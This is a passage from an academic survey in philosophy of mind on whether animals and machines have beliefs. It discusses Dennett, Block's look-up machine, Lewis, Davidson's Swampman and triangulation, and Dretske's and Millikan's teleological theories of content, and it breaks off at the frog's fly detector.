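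Animals make mistakes, so Bennett loosens the condition. The situation only has to seem, to an animal with those senses, like one in which it really could get food. The animal then has to do what would probably get it food in such a situation.

The same reasoning helps settle which beliefs and desires to ascribe. When a monkey gives an alarm call, it may want its companions to think that a leopard is near, or it may only want them to climb a tree. To support the first interpretation, we would need cases in which the call was unlikely to send them up trees but likely to prompt another suitable response to a leopard.

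Bennett also denies that we need to know an animal's purpose or origin to say when it is wrong. Suppose an animal usually snaps up flies but sometimes snaps up a piece of bark blown past. It may think each time that it is getting a fly, or only that it is getting something small and dark. If it also catches flies in other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, we have evidence that it wants flies and was wrong about the bark. The coin-detector has no other behaviour that could provide such evidence. Bennett concludes that we can say it makes no errors without having to say the same of complex animals. In his view, a vending machine is even further from having beliefs than a thermostat, because it does nothing to bring about any goal.

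Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replies that he deliberately chose a device too simple for anyone to suspect a hidden fact about what its states mean, and he challenges his opponents to show what changes in more complicated cases. He also doubts that the unity condition draws a sharp line. Behavior that one theorist describes as food-seeking may be, to another, a long list of separate reflexes for which "food-seeking" is only shorthand. No real animal seeks food in every situation where it could get it, so all animals only approximate the ideal.

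Bennett can accept much of this, because he also treats unity as a matter of degree and insists only that some things have too little of it to count. He has a good test for telling a pattern from a list, which is whether it lets us predict new cases. If we know only that an animal has reflexes for running and climbing to get food, we have no reason to expect it to dig when digging is the only way to get it. But we have some reason to expect digging if the animal can learn from experience which movements bring food, or if evolution equipped its ancestors with many ways of getting it. Dennett agrees that learning and evolution can justify such predictions. With the thermostat, there is no new behaviour of this kind to predict.

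### Block's look-up machine

Dennett and Bennett both look for the right patterns in what a system does. Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that no pattern of behaviour is enough, even if we include everything the system would do in other circumstances. He rejects the idea that a machine is intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason, if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it.

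English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who record every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can go on like this for an hour, whatever the person types. Block thinks the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the wit in its replies comes from the programmers.

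Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but they are no evidence of the copyist's ability. Block accepts that a machine would have intelligence of its own, rather than merely echoing its makers, if programmers gave it general ways to learn and solve problems.

The method works for movement as well as conversation. A creature could be intelligent even if its eyes registered only patterns of black and white dots, like those in a newspaper photograph. It could receive only a finite number of sequences of stimuli in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a sensible movement for each one. This makes the objection a serious one for Dennett, because a robot that ran on such a list would show all the responsiveness he asks for. For example, if someone moved it from Winnipeg to Cairo,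 it would take off its coat because that would be the next movement on its list.

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block takes an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

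Dennett makes a related point in *True Believers* about explosive growth. When engineers make a system's behaviour slightly more varied, its inner complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. Brains are finite, compact and fast, so they must rely on some economical principles that apply to endlessly many new cases. On this view, behaviour as versatile as a person's is excellent evidence of the right sort of inner organisation, but only evidence. Block points out that requiring intelligent systems to avoid this explosive growth sets a condition on how they work inside, which is what he wanted to establish.

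Block's argument succeeds against the claim that being a believer is nothing more than being predictable from the intentional stance. But it has only a limited effect on the rest of Dennett's view, because an interpretationist can let certain inner facts rule out a system as a believer. Byrne allows for this when he discusses a similar case from Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls a brainless human body using a vast list of what a typical person would do. Peacocke thinks the body has no beliefs, but Byrne finds this debatable.

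The objection matters more in practice for short tests. Block suggests that a machine with a fairly small store of conversations and some verbal tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation. Long and varied tests are much better evidence, because such a machine would run out of stored answers.

### What an interpreter may start from

Dennett's interpreter works much as we do in everyday life. Other interpretationists have tried to state exactly which facts an interpretation has to fit. David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his beliefs, his desires or the meaning of his words. The physical facts include his history, the light and sound that reach him, how his parts work and what would happen if things were different. Lewis asks how these facts determine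 the rest. His answer is a set of six principles, drawn from common sense, which a correct interpretation of Karl must satisfy as well as possible. The two most important for belief and desire link Karl's mind to what has happened to him and to what he does:

- **Charity.** Some shared way of reasoning must lead roughly from our life histories of evidence to our beliefs, and from Karl's to his. Some shared basic values must likewise lead from our beliefs to our desires, and from his beliefs to his.
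- **Rationalisation.** Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does. Of the things he could do, he should do the one with the best expected outcome, given how likely he thinks each outcome is and how much he wants it.

Charity doesn't require us to think Karl agrees with us. If his evidence is misleading and would have led us into an error, we should ascribe the same error to him. His beliefs and desires will only approximately match those we would have had in his place, because training also affects people, and Karl may never have learned to distrust hasty generalisations or to like raw eel.

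Karl's past surroundings therefore matter through the evidence they gave him. But Lewis wants to describe what he later called belief "in the head". In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he gives the example of Pierre, who has heard of a pretty city under the name "Londres". We would ordinarily say that Pierre believes London is pretty. If that name had referred to Bristol, we would say he believed Bristol was pretty, even if his psychology were the same. Lewis leaves this difference out of his interpretation. He would presumably also leave out which boiler a belief is about, whereas Dennett needs it to complete the interpretation. Lewis and Dennett can still agree about the facts, since both hold that ordinary reports of belief depend on how the believer is embedded in its surroundings.

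The postscripts also make Karl's beliefs depend on other people. If a certain state of one model of calculator stores a number in a memory register, a faulty calculator of that model in the same state also stores that number, even if the state has unusual effects there. Similarly, we should find the scheme of interpretation that works best for Karl's kind as a whole and apply it to him. Because the scheme assigns beliefs based on a person's physical state at the time, it could assign ordinary beliefs to someone with a very strange past, or no past at all, as long as he counted as one of the kind.

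Lewis also thinks that the scheme should identify at least some attitudes with particular physical states. Block's machine would do badly on this requirement, because only its place in the recordings changes during a conversation. It has no separate state that could be the belief that it is raining and could combine with different desires.

Robert Williams (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, gives the interpreter a richer starting point than Lewis does. Lewis starts with raw behaviour, so his data include the path Karl's fingers take but not the fact that he is signing a cheque. Williams first explains how perceptions and intentions come to be about things, and then turns to beliefs and desires. He bases this first layer on causation and on functions, the jobs that parts of a system do. According to his summary of the book, *The Metaphysics of Representation: Précis*, a part has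 a function because its properties help to explain how the whole system can do what it does.

Suppose Sally, who has not yet learned to speak, looks at a tomato. Williams holds that her perceptual state already represents a round thing in front of her, and that what it represents depends partly on things outside her. Seeing a round thing gives her a reason to believe that one is there, so the interpretation that makes her most reasonable will include that belief. Lewis's interpreter has to work out that she has this belief from the light entering her eyes and the movements of her arms.

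Williams's starting point rules out many strange interpretations, because Sally's beliefs must fit what she sees and what she is trying to do. But it also means his theory needs a separate account of functions. If a part can have a function only because of what it did in the past, then a system without the right history would have no perceptions or intentions for an interpreter to start from.

### Whether belief depends on the observer

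If having beliefs means being predictable from a certain stance, beliefs may seem to exist only for those who take that stance. Some of Dennett's earlier wording encouraged this reading. Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes him as describing beliefs as "idealized fictions" in a method for predicting action. Williams adds that the view would be circular, because if Ana's beliefs depended on an interpreter's beliefs and interests, the interpreter's beliefs would depend on someone else's, and so on.

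Dennett addresses a version of this objection that he credits to Robert Nozick. Suppose brilliant Martians could predict everything we do from the motions of our particles. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict us than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat. Dennett replies that they would still miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and the Martians miss the pattern unless they see what these ways have in common.

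He then imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what will happen after a telephone call. A woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband will be home within the hour, with his boss and a bottle of wine. From the call, the human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict the same thing only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. Without the concepts of belief and desire, the Martian would find the human's success miraculous.

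The interpreter's limits and interests need not affect which interpretation is correct. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* points out that bees see ultraviolet light, and that our inability to see it is no reason to deny that they do. Similarly, if a lion's interests differ from ours, the correct interpretation of the lion should reflect its interests. Lewis avoids the problem more directly, because his all-knowing interpreter is only a dramatic device that he could drop without changing the theory.

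Dennett's reply shows that the patterns are objective, but not that having them is enough for having beliefs, since Block's robot would display them too. Even though the patterns are objective, two interpretations may fit equally well when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory views, and Dennett accepts that there is then no further fact about which is right. Lewis allows for this when no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly. But if two conflicting accounts of Karl's beliefs and desires both satisfied them perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles.

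## The view that thought requires past contact with the world

Under Lewis's scheme, someone with no past could have ordinary beliefs, but Davidson held that such a person would have none. He agreed with Lewis and Dennett that anything with beliefs must be interpretable, but he thought that what it believes depends on its history with the things around it and with other speakers. He applied this view to machines in two essays from 1990, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation", both collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004).

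### Turing's test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge types questions to a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell from their typed answers which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30% chance of fooling an average judge in a five-minute interview. Davidson thought this prediction was probably right, but he was more interested in whether the game is a good test of thought.

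He had some sympathy with hiding the computer's body. If he discovered that his best friend was made of silicon, he would still think his friend was a person and would change his mind about what people can be made of. He also didn't mind that the judge has only outward evidence, but he thought the judge gets too little of it.

To show this, Davidson simplifies the game so that there is one hidden object and the judge has to say whether it thinks. In everyday life, we can usually tell that someone thinks without knowing any of her thoughts, because we can see that she is human. A judge with only a screen has to rely on the object's words. Those words are evidence of thought only if the object means something by them, and the judge can't know that it does without knowing what it means.

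Davidson accepts that if the machine's answers are in perfect English and show a good knowledge of the world, thought must be responsible for them, not accident. But the thought may be the programmer's. Someone who understands English could program the machine to put "Paris" after "the capital of France is" without giving it any connection to Paris or France. The judge would be right to treat the answers as meaningful, as we treat a printed timetable, but would have no reason to think that the machine meant anything by them.

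Block's objection to his look-up machine would not apply to a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, but Davidson's objection would if nothing connected that machine's words to things.

### The dog and the cog

Davidson next lets the judge see the object and watch it deal with its surroundings. It says "That's a dog" when a dog comes in but not when a cat does, and as far as the judge can tell, it uses all its other words as he does. If the object were a person, the judge could reasonably assume that it had learned to call dogs "dogs" through experience of dogs. He can't assume this about a computer, because an engineer may have given it a camera and programmed it to produce the sentence.

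To show why the origin of the disposition matters, Davidson adapts Putnam's Twin Earth. He imagines a man who has never encountered a dog but has encountered cogs, different animals that look exactly like dogs. The man calls them "dogs". When he first sees a real dog, he says "That's a dog", as we would, but he is mistaken because his word applies to cogs. The computer has no experience of either animal, so Davidson concludes that it can't mean dog by "dog", and that there is no reason to think it means anything at all.

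The example supports the claim about dogs better than the claim about meaning anything at all. The man's history determines which animals his word is about, but he is a thinker throughout. To reach his conclusion about the computer, Davidson has to assume that only history can give a word something to be about. One could instead hold that a system's present dispositions do this when it has no past that could. On that view, the computer's word might apply to anything that looks like a dog, including cogs, and Davidson's example does not rule this out.

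Davidson did not conclude that machines can't think. A judge who can't infer a machine's history from its appearance can observe some of that history by watching the machine for long enough. Turing had suggested giving a computer sense organs and letting it learn as a child does, though he saw this only as an efficient way to build a mature mind.

### What a thinker can do without

In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson asks what we could take away from a person and still have a thinker. He would not require a natural origin, since someone could in principle build an object exactly like a person. He would also accept a different material, such as silicon or even reconstituted orange juice, if it worked in the same way. Size and shape matter only if they make communication too hard.

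Davidson says that no creature can have a thought about stars or squid unless the thought somehow traces back to actual stars or squid. The connection can be indirect, since he allows that people can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon. He requires only that a thinker's thoughts and language as a whole rest on some direct contact with things. A language model that has learned only from text would not meet this requirement unless text itself counts as contact.

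Davidson also argues that the computers of his day would need a great many more beliefs and desires in order to think. A computer may display the information that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. It doesn't know this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Similarly, a player has to want to win in order to play chess and not merely produce moves. Wanting to win takes a general idea of winning, which takes some idea of rules and games. Davidson says we can't interpret a system as having beliefs or aims until it has much of the basic information that people have, though it may already contain representations of facts and even strategies.

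A belief requires many others because its relations to them help make it the belief it is. Someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu should also believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. People do contradict themselves, but if a system's states routinely broke such simple connections, we would have no grounds for saying that any of them was a belief about Tahiti. Davidson does not list the beliefs that a particular belief requires. A thinker can hold the belief while lacking almost any one of the others, but not while lacking most of them.

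For the same reason, he thinks we could not learn what a machine thinks from its program, which deals only with the form of symbols. He compares this to counting animals after forgetting the words "sheep" and "goat". We could number the animals and list numbers 3, 9, 10 and 11 as the goats, but we could not say what the goats have in common or state a rule that would apply to the next animal.

The need for many beliefs explains why a thermostat or a chess program falls short of thought, but it is separate from the need for a history, because a system could have an enormous network of connected states without any past contact with the world.

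### Swampman

Davidson had already described such a system in a 1987 essay, which appears in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001). He imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and appears to return their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and no one can tell it from Davidson.

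But Davidson says there is a difference. Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and he can't remember the house. He doesn't mean "house" by the sound he makes, because he did not learn it in a setting that would give it that meaning or any other. Davidson concludes that Swampman has no thoughts.

It is easy to accept Davidson's claim that Swampman can't recognise or remember anything, since nobody can remember a war that ended before she was born. His claim that Swampman has no thoughts is much harder to accept, because it implies that Swampman doesn't think he is wet even when he is soaked.

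Davidson adds in a note that Swampman only needs time to acquire a history, and that his accidental origin isn't the problem. But it is hard to see how he could begin to think if having one belief requires having many. No single meeting with a friend, a door or a house could give him a whole network of beliefs. Davidson held that thought comes in degrees, and that we lack words for half-formed minds. This is plausible for a child, who changes a great deal while learning to speak. But Swampman's brain and behaviour might hardly change between his first day, when he supposedly thinks nothing, and the day when he thinks as we do.

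Some philosophers accept that Swampman has no thoughts. Papineau (2022), like others who explain content by selection and learning, argues that a history of selection is part of the nature of mental representation. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, points out that Swampman lacks two kinds of history. Davidson was concerned with his missing personal past, whereas she is more concerned that he has no evolutionary past. A creature can have one kind of history with little of the other, since a newborn baby has a long evolutionary history but has had hardly any dealings with the world.

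Others think that Swampman obviously has thoughts, since he could tell us what he would prefer to do and give sensible reasons. An internalist can say that Swampman thinks whatever Davidson would have thought, apart from thoughts that involve particular people and places. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, looks for a compromise in which Swampman's states come to have content at once, but content still depends on structures that persist because of what they do.

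A third group rejects the Swampman case as evidence. Millikan argues that sciences study kinds whose members are alike for a reason. Human beings are alike because they share a history. Swampman is like them only by coincidence, so he is no more an example of a thinker than of a human being. *Why Swampman Would Not Even Get as Far as Thinking It Was* rejects the story on its own terms, because Swampman comes into existence suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. This objection seems minor, since two things can be alike inside without being in the same place.

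Millikan's objection is stronger, but Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, uses Swampman in a way that avoids it. Researchers have shown frogs pieces of cardboard to find out which features of prey make them attack, and it doesn't matter that cardboard isn't prey. In the same way, we can imagine a thinker without a history and see whether our explanations still work. Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both laboratories would use representations to explain how their subject finds his way around or learns a pattern, and Richmond sees no way in which the Swampman laboratory would do worse. He concludes that these explanations don't depend on a history of selection.

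Richmond leaves out abilities that we define by someone's past, such as recognising one's own mother. Davidson could say that meaning something by "house" is another such ability. But he would then have to explain why states that function so much like beliefs are not beliefs of any kind.

Rejecting the Swampman case would not refute Davidson, who said his view did not depend on science fiction. He based it on how we interpret one another. If someone accepts a sentence when, and only when, she sees the moon, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". But Swampman would also accept the sentence only on seeing the moon, so the same reasoning applies to him. The example shows that an interpreter needs to know what things prompt a speaker's words, but not that those things must have prompted the speaker before.

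### From "no one could tell" to "it does not think"

Davidson's essay on Turing begins with a judge who can't tell what a machine means and ends with the claim that an artefact thinks only if a human interpreter can understand it. The judge's failure doesn't establish this claim, just as our failure to see a car's colour in the dark doesn't show that it has none. So far, the argument shows only that we need evidence about a system's environment to tell what it believes.

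In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig (2011) quotes a further premise of Davidson's from an earlier paper. According to this premise, something is not part of what a speaker means if nobody could work it out from all the relevant evidence, because language is for communicating and others must be able to decipher it. The premise links what a speaker means to what an interpreter with all the evidence could find out, but the judge at the screen has very little evidence.

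The premise also does not show that Swampman has no thoughts. An interpreter who knew everything about his behaviour and surroundings could interpret him as easily as she could Davidson, and her interpretation would fit everything Swampman said and did. Davidson has to say that it would still be false, because Swampman's sounds have the wrong past. His conclusion therefore rests on a further premise, that a thinker's most basic thoughts are about things that have caused such thoughts in the past. This further premise is compatible with meaning being public, since others can discover a thinker's history, but it does not follow from meaning being public.

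Ludwig thinks Davidson's own method counts against a historical requirement. An interpreter uses what people have said and done to work out what they would say and do in other circumstances. If she already knew what they would say and do, and knew their present environment, she would have what she needed to interpret them. We find out whether someone has a concept by looking at what he can do with it, not at how he got it.

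Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, denies that Davidson took the disputed step, at least for creatures without language. On Couto's reading, Davidson held only that we could never confirm that they think. This reading would make his view more modest, but it is hard to reconcile with some of what he wrote. He said outright that dogs do not have beliefs. When he asked what a solitary creature is responding to, he insisted that without a second creature there is no answer, not just that we couldn't verify one.

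### Triangulation

Davidson's reason was an argument he called triangulation. Suppose a dog has learned to expect food when a bell rings, and salivates at the sound. We say the dog is responding to the bell, but we could also say it is responding to vibrations in the air near its ears, or to activity in its nerves. These are even more reliable causes of its response, since something may stop the sound from reaching the dog. Nothing about the dog by itself makes the bell the right choice. Davidson thought the same would be true of a thinker who had always been alone.

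Suppose a child is learning the word "table" from a teacher. Both find tables alike, and the teacher also finds the child's utterances of "table" alike and rewards them. One causal chain runs from the table to the child and another from the table to the teacher. The chains share the table but not the activity in each person's nerves, so Davidson identifies the table as what the child is responding to.

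This is not yet enough for thought. Fish in a school respond to one another as well as to their surroundings, and some monkeys have different alarm calls for snakes, eagles and lions. Davidson holds that to have the concept of a table, the child must also know that the teacher is responding to the same thing, which requires the two to communicate in language.

Davidson also uses triangulation to explain how a thinker gets the idea of being wrong. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you empty it and find nothing. You are surprised, and Davidson thinks this involves realising that your belief was false. He argues that anything with beliefs must be capable of such surprise, and must therefore have the concept of a belief and the idea of a truth that doesn't depend on what it believes.

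Davidson suggests that we get this idea from other people, because their reactions sometimes differ from ours. He compares a solitary creature to someone bolted to the ground, who can't work out how far away things are because that takes two viewpoints. In this comparison, language provides the second viewpoint. Davidson admits that he doesn't know how to prove that only language could do this, and offers the comparison instead.

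His view thus requires a past with things and a past with other speakers:

| Case | Past contact with things | Past communication in language | Does it think, for Davidson? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson Crusoe, shipwrecked as an adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Robinson who has always been alone | Yes | No | No |
| A pet dog | Yes | No | No |
| Swampman on his first day | No | No | No |

### Whether a second creature helps

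Ludwig objects that two creatures' responses share many causes. If two people watching the news cry out together, the picture on the screen caused both cries, but so did the signal, the events in the studio and the distant event being reported. Likewise, the carpenter who made the table is a cause of both the child's response and the teacher's. Triangulation rules out causes that affect only one of the two responses, but not shared causes that come before the table in the causal chain.

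Davidson answers that we pick out tables because we naturally find tables alike. People surely do interpret one another this way, but Ludwig points out that the answer relies on facts about the interpreter's own mind, whereas Davidson meant to show that publicly available facts about behaviour and causes are enough. The answer also assumes that the other creature finds the same things alike. We have good evidence of this for other people, but it need not hold for every possible thinker.

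Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, argues that triangulation does not even rule out causes close to the body. A Robinson who has always been alone says "banana" when he sees one. His word might refer to bananas or to stimulations that come from bananas. Any banana could produce such stimulations, and by definition nothing else could, so "There is a banana" can be true in exactly the same situations on both interpretations. If Friday arrives and they start to talk, we can reinterpret Friday's words in the same way, including even the phrase "the common cause of our responses".

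Montminy thinks this ambiguity is harmless. Davidson himself accepted that there may be no fact about whether a word refers to bananas or to attached parts of bananas, but he did not conclude that people who use the word have no thoughts. Friday's arrival does not remove the ambiguity, though, so if it is harmless when Robinson is with Friday, it should also be harmless when he is alone.

A solitary creature also seems able to discover its own mistakes. Robinson sees a stick half under water and takes it to be bent, but from another angle it looks straight. He expects a stone to sink in the pond, as stones always have, but the pond has frozen and the stone bounces. Ludwig describes someone who sees a man on a hillside, walks closer and finds a withered tree. In each case, one thinker has two views of the same thing at different times and can tell that they conflict.

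Davidson could reply that these stories assume that a solitary creature has beliefs, which is what he denies. So they don't prove him wrong. But he had no proof that the idea of error must come from other people, so the stories leave the question open. Montminy adds that surprise need not involve a belief about one's beliefs. It might just be a change of belief along with a startled reaction.

Jason Bridges argues that Davidson's arguments get most of their support from an indefensible conception of animal life. When a dog barks up the wrong tree, we say that it believes the squirrel is there, and Ludwig notes that we have no better explanation. Davidson replied that an ignorant observer might have no better explanation of a heat-seeking missile's behaviour than that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. But we can explain the missile's behaviour better by saying that its designers wanted to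 destroy aeroplanes. As Davidson admitted, we often have no such alternative for animals, and their behaviour is much more varied.

Even if thought requires triangulation, it is unclear why the triangulation must already have happened. Montminy compares Robinson looking at a banana before he has met Friday with Robinson in the same situation afterwards. On Davidson's view, Robinson is talking about the banana only on the later occasion. Yet the meeting is not supposed to have taught him to look at things differently, so the only difference is that it has happened. Montminy thinks Davidson's arguments show at most that a thinker must be able to triangulate. Similarly, a surface may be red because normal observers would judge it to be red, even if nobody has ever seen it. Montminy leaves open whether thought also requires past contact with things, so this objection does not settle whether Swampman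 thinks.

Verheggen (2018) defends triangulation in *Davidson’s Semantic Externalism*, arguing that it vindicates Davidson's earlier assumptions that language is essentially public and that speakers need the concept of objectivity. A later version combines triangulation's two roles in one argument. A word is about tables only if there is a difference between using it correctly and incorrectly, so whatever connects it to tables must also provide a standard of correctness. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* finds advantages in this version but no convincing case that triangulation fixes what thoughts are about, or that the concept of objectivity requires communication. The combined argument explains why Davidson's two questions belong together, but it would still have to show that a solitary creature can't correct itself.

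### Thoughts that may need no contact

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, argues that even if nobody can think about Plato without some causal connection to him, it follows only that a machine without such connections can't think about some things, not that it can't think at all. Kuczynski compares the machine to a brain in a vat, which can't think about Socrates but can still think. Someone dreaming of unicorns is also thinking, although there are no unicorns to be in contact with.

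The dream is a weak example, because the dreamer has seen horses and horns. Kuczynski's better example is the concept of a leg, which we define by what legs do for an animal. A thinker who knew what legs do could have the concept without ever having come across one. Some thoughts also require no connection to particular objects. Thinking that Toonces the cat is chasing Fido the dog requires some connection to both animals, but one can think that a creature with pointed ears is chasing a creature with floppy ears without being connected to either. Mathematics seems to require even less. Kuczynski says that if someone put the brain from the vat into a body, it would be as good at mathematics as its duplicate with an ordinary past.

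Davidson could answer that one belief requires many, so we can't take away a thinker's beliefs about the world and leave its arithmetic as it was. This rules out a creature whose only thought is that two and two make four, but not Chalmers's pure thinker, which has a whole system of thoughts about numbers, objects and causes. To rule out the pure thinker, Davidson needs the stronger claim that every thinker must have some thoughts about things it has encountered. He supports this claim by pointing out that interpreters have to start with sentences a speaker accepts in the presence of things they can both observe. But this is a fact about how we come to understand speakers, and a pure thinker might never speak to anyone.

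Kuczynski argues that if every thought needed causal ties to the world, a duplicate of Einstein's brain that had always been in a vat would have no thoughts. It would hardly be stupid, though, so we would have to stop defining intelligence as skill in seeing how thoughts bear on one another. Davidson's view partly allows for this, since he accepted that a machine could contain information and strategies without having beliefs or aims.

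## The view that beliefs must have been shaped by what they are about

Davidson thought that a machine would need the right kind of past to have beliefs, but he said little about how a past turns information into belief. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske proposed that a state carrying information becomes a belief when learning makes it a cause of some behaviour because of that information. Ruth Millikan thought evolution could do this too. On both accounts, what a state is about depends on what shaped it.

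### Why carrying information is not yet believing

A doorbell normally rings because someone is pressing the button, so the ring carries the information that someone is there. If a short circuit sets it off, the ring doesn't carry that information. It may mislead the people in the house, but it doesn't carry false information, because on Dretske's definition nothing can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a version of the definition. With background conditions such as sound wiring held fixed, a state C indicates a fact F when F holds and C guarantees it:

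C indicates F if and only if F is true and P(F | C) = 1

A belief can be false, so having a belief can't simply be a matter of indicating something.

If a state is about whatever causes it, it can never be mistaken. Suppose cats usually cause a certain state in Joan, and one evening a small fox causes it. We want to say that she has mistaken the fox for a cat. But on this theory her state is about cats or small foxes, so she has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because each apparent error adds another item to the state's content, which becomes a list joined by "or".

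Functions could explain how a representation can be wrong, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A column of mercury in a glass tube responds to both temperature and air pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, people could use it to measure either, and its function determines which one it measures. If it is a thermometer, a reading distorted by pressure is wrong. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. But a thermometer gets its function from people's purposes, as Dennett's coin-detector does. If our beliefs got their functions the same way, we would still have to explain how those purposes came to be about anything.

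### What learning adds

Dretske's answer is that learning can give a state a function without anyone intending it. Suppose that a young bird eats a striped beetle and finds it foul. After a few such meals, it turns away from striped beetles. Dretske's account would explain the change in four steps:

1. Striped beetles put the bird's visual system into a certain state, C. Everything with those stripes in the bird's neighbourhood tastes foul, so C indicates that something foul is there.
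2. At first, C does not make the bird turn away.
3. When the bird does turn away while in C, it avoids the foul taste, and learning connects C to turning away. The connection forms because C indicates something foul. If C had occurred just as often in front of good food, the bird would not have learned to turn away.
4. C now has the function of indicating something foul. The bird has a simple belief that something foul is there.

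Now a harmless fly with the same stripes arrives from elsewhere. It puts the bird into C, and the bird turns away. Nothing foul is there for C to indicate, but C still has the function of indicating something foul, so the bird is wrong about the fly.

C makes the bird turn away through its electrical effects, so what C is about may seem to make no difference, as with the two Oscars. Dretske replied by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske 2004) defines a triggering cause as one that comes before an effect that regularly follows it, and a structuring cause as what makes the triggering cause produce that effect. In its example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

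The sight of the fly triggers the bird's turning away. The structuring cause is that C indicated something foul while the bird was learning. The bird's nerves explain how C moves it, and its past encounters with beetles explain why C moves it away instead of towards its food. The two explanations are compatible because they answer different questions.

### Whether the content comes too late

The bird's belief seems to arise too late to explain why C controls its movement. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that C acquires its function only by coming to control that movement. The function therefore can't explain how C came to control it, just as a medal for a rescue can't explain the rescue. C came to control the movement because it had indicated something foul in the past, and indicating something is not yet representing it.

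A defender of Dretske can reply that mentioning the content still points us to the real cause. Ludwig finds this implausible, and asks why we don't simply mention the real cause. But we often explain things indirectly. For example, we might say that a man flinches at fireworks because he is a war veteran. His status as a veteran doesn't make him flinch, but it tells us that he was in a war, which does explain it. This reply shows how beliefs could be relevant to explaining behaviour, but it doesn't show that their content causes anything, as Dretske wanted to show.

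Another difficulty is that learning connects C to one kind of movement, while a belief can lead to almost any. In Ludwig's example, a man who believes you have insulted him may do nothing, insult you back or start plotting your downfall, depending on what else he thinks and wants. If he does something he has never done before, a past connection between his belief and some other movement doesn't explain it. Dretske could reply that learning gives a state a flexible role among many other states. Ludwig doubts that reward could give a state such a role, because reward depends on what reaches the senses, whereas the role depends on what the belief is about. The account fits the bird much better than it fits Ana and her umbrella.

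*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports that critics also faulted Dretske for explaining why one type of state causes one type of movement, when they wanted to know how content matters each time someone acts. Like Davidson, Dretske has to deny that Swampman acts for reasons. Ludwig thinks we would readily explain someone's actions by his reasons even if we knew he had existed for only five minutes.

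### What a state's users needed it to match

Millikan pays more attention to how a system uses a state than to what the state indicates. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers nearby dive. The beaver that slaps is the producer of the splash, and those that dive are its consumers. To find out what the splash means, Millikan asks what had to be true when diving in response to a splash helped the ancestors of today's beavers survive. There had to be danger at the place and time of the splash, since otherwise diving wasted energy. The splash therefore means that there is danger there and then. Producers and consumers can also be parts of one animal, such as its eyes and the system that controls its movements.

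On this account, a splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms, as long as the real ones did enough good. Dretske's account is more demanding, because a state has to guarantee a fact in order to indicate it. Millikan's also explains how signals can have new contents. The dance of a honeybee that has found nectar varies in direction and length, and the bees that follow it fly accordingly:

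direction and length of the dance → direction and distance of the nectar

A dance with a new combination of direction and length still has content, because the rule covers it. It is false if there is no nectar at the spot it indicates.

But if selection is enough for content, many things without minds have states with content. Colin Allen's *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial* (2001) describes African acacias that put more tannin into their leaves when antelope browse on them, sometimes enough to kill the antelope. They also release ethylene, and acacias up to fifty yards downwind respond by raising their own tannin within ten minutes. On Millikan's account, the ethylene is about browsing animals. If we accept this but deny that trees have beliefs, then a selected signal is not enough for a belief. Dretske rules out the acacias by requiring the individual to have learned its response.

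### The frog's fly detector

Frogs dart out their tongues at small, dark, moving things. These are usually insects, but a frog will also snap at a lead pellet if someone tosses one past it. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the state in the frog's visual system means:

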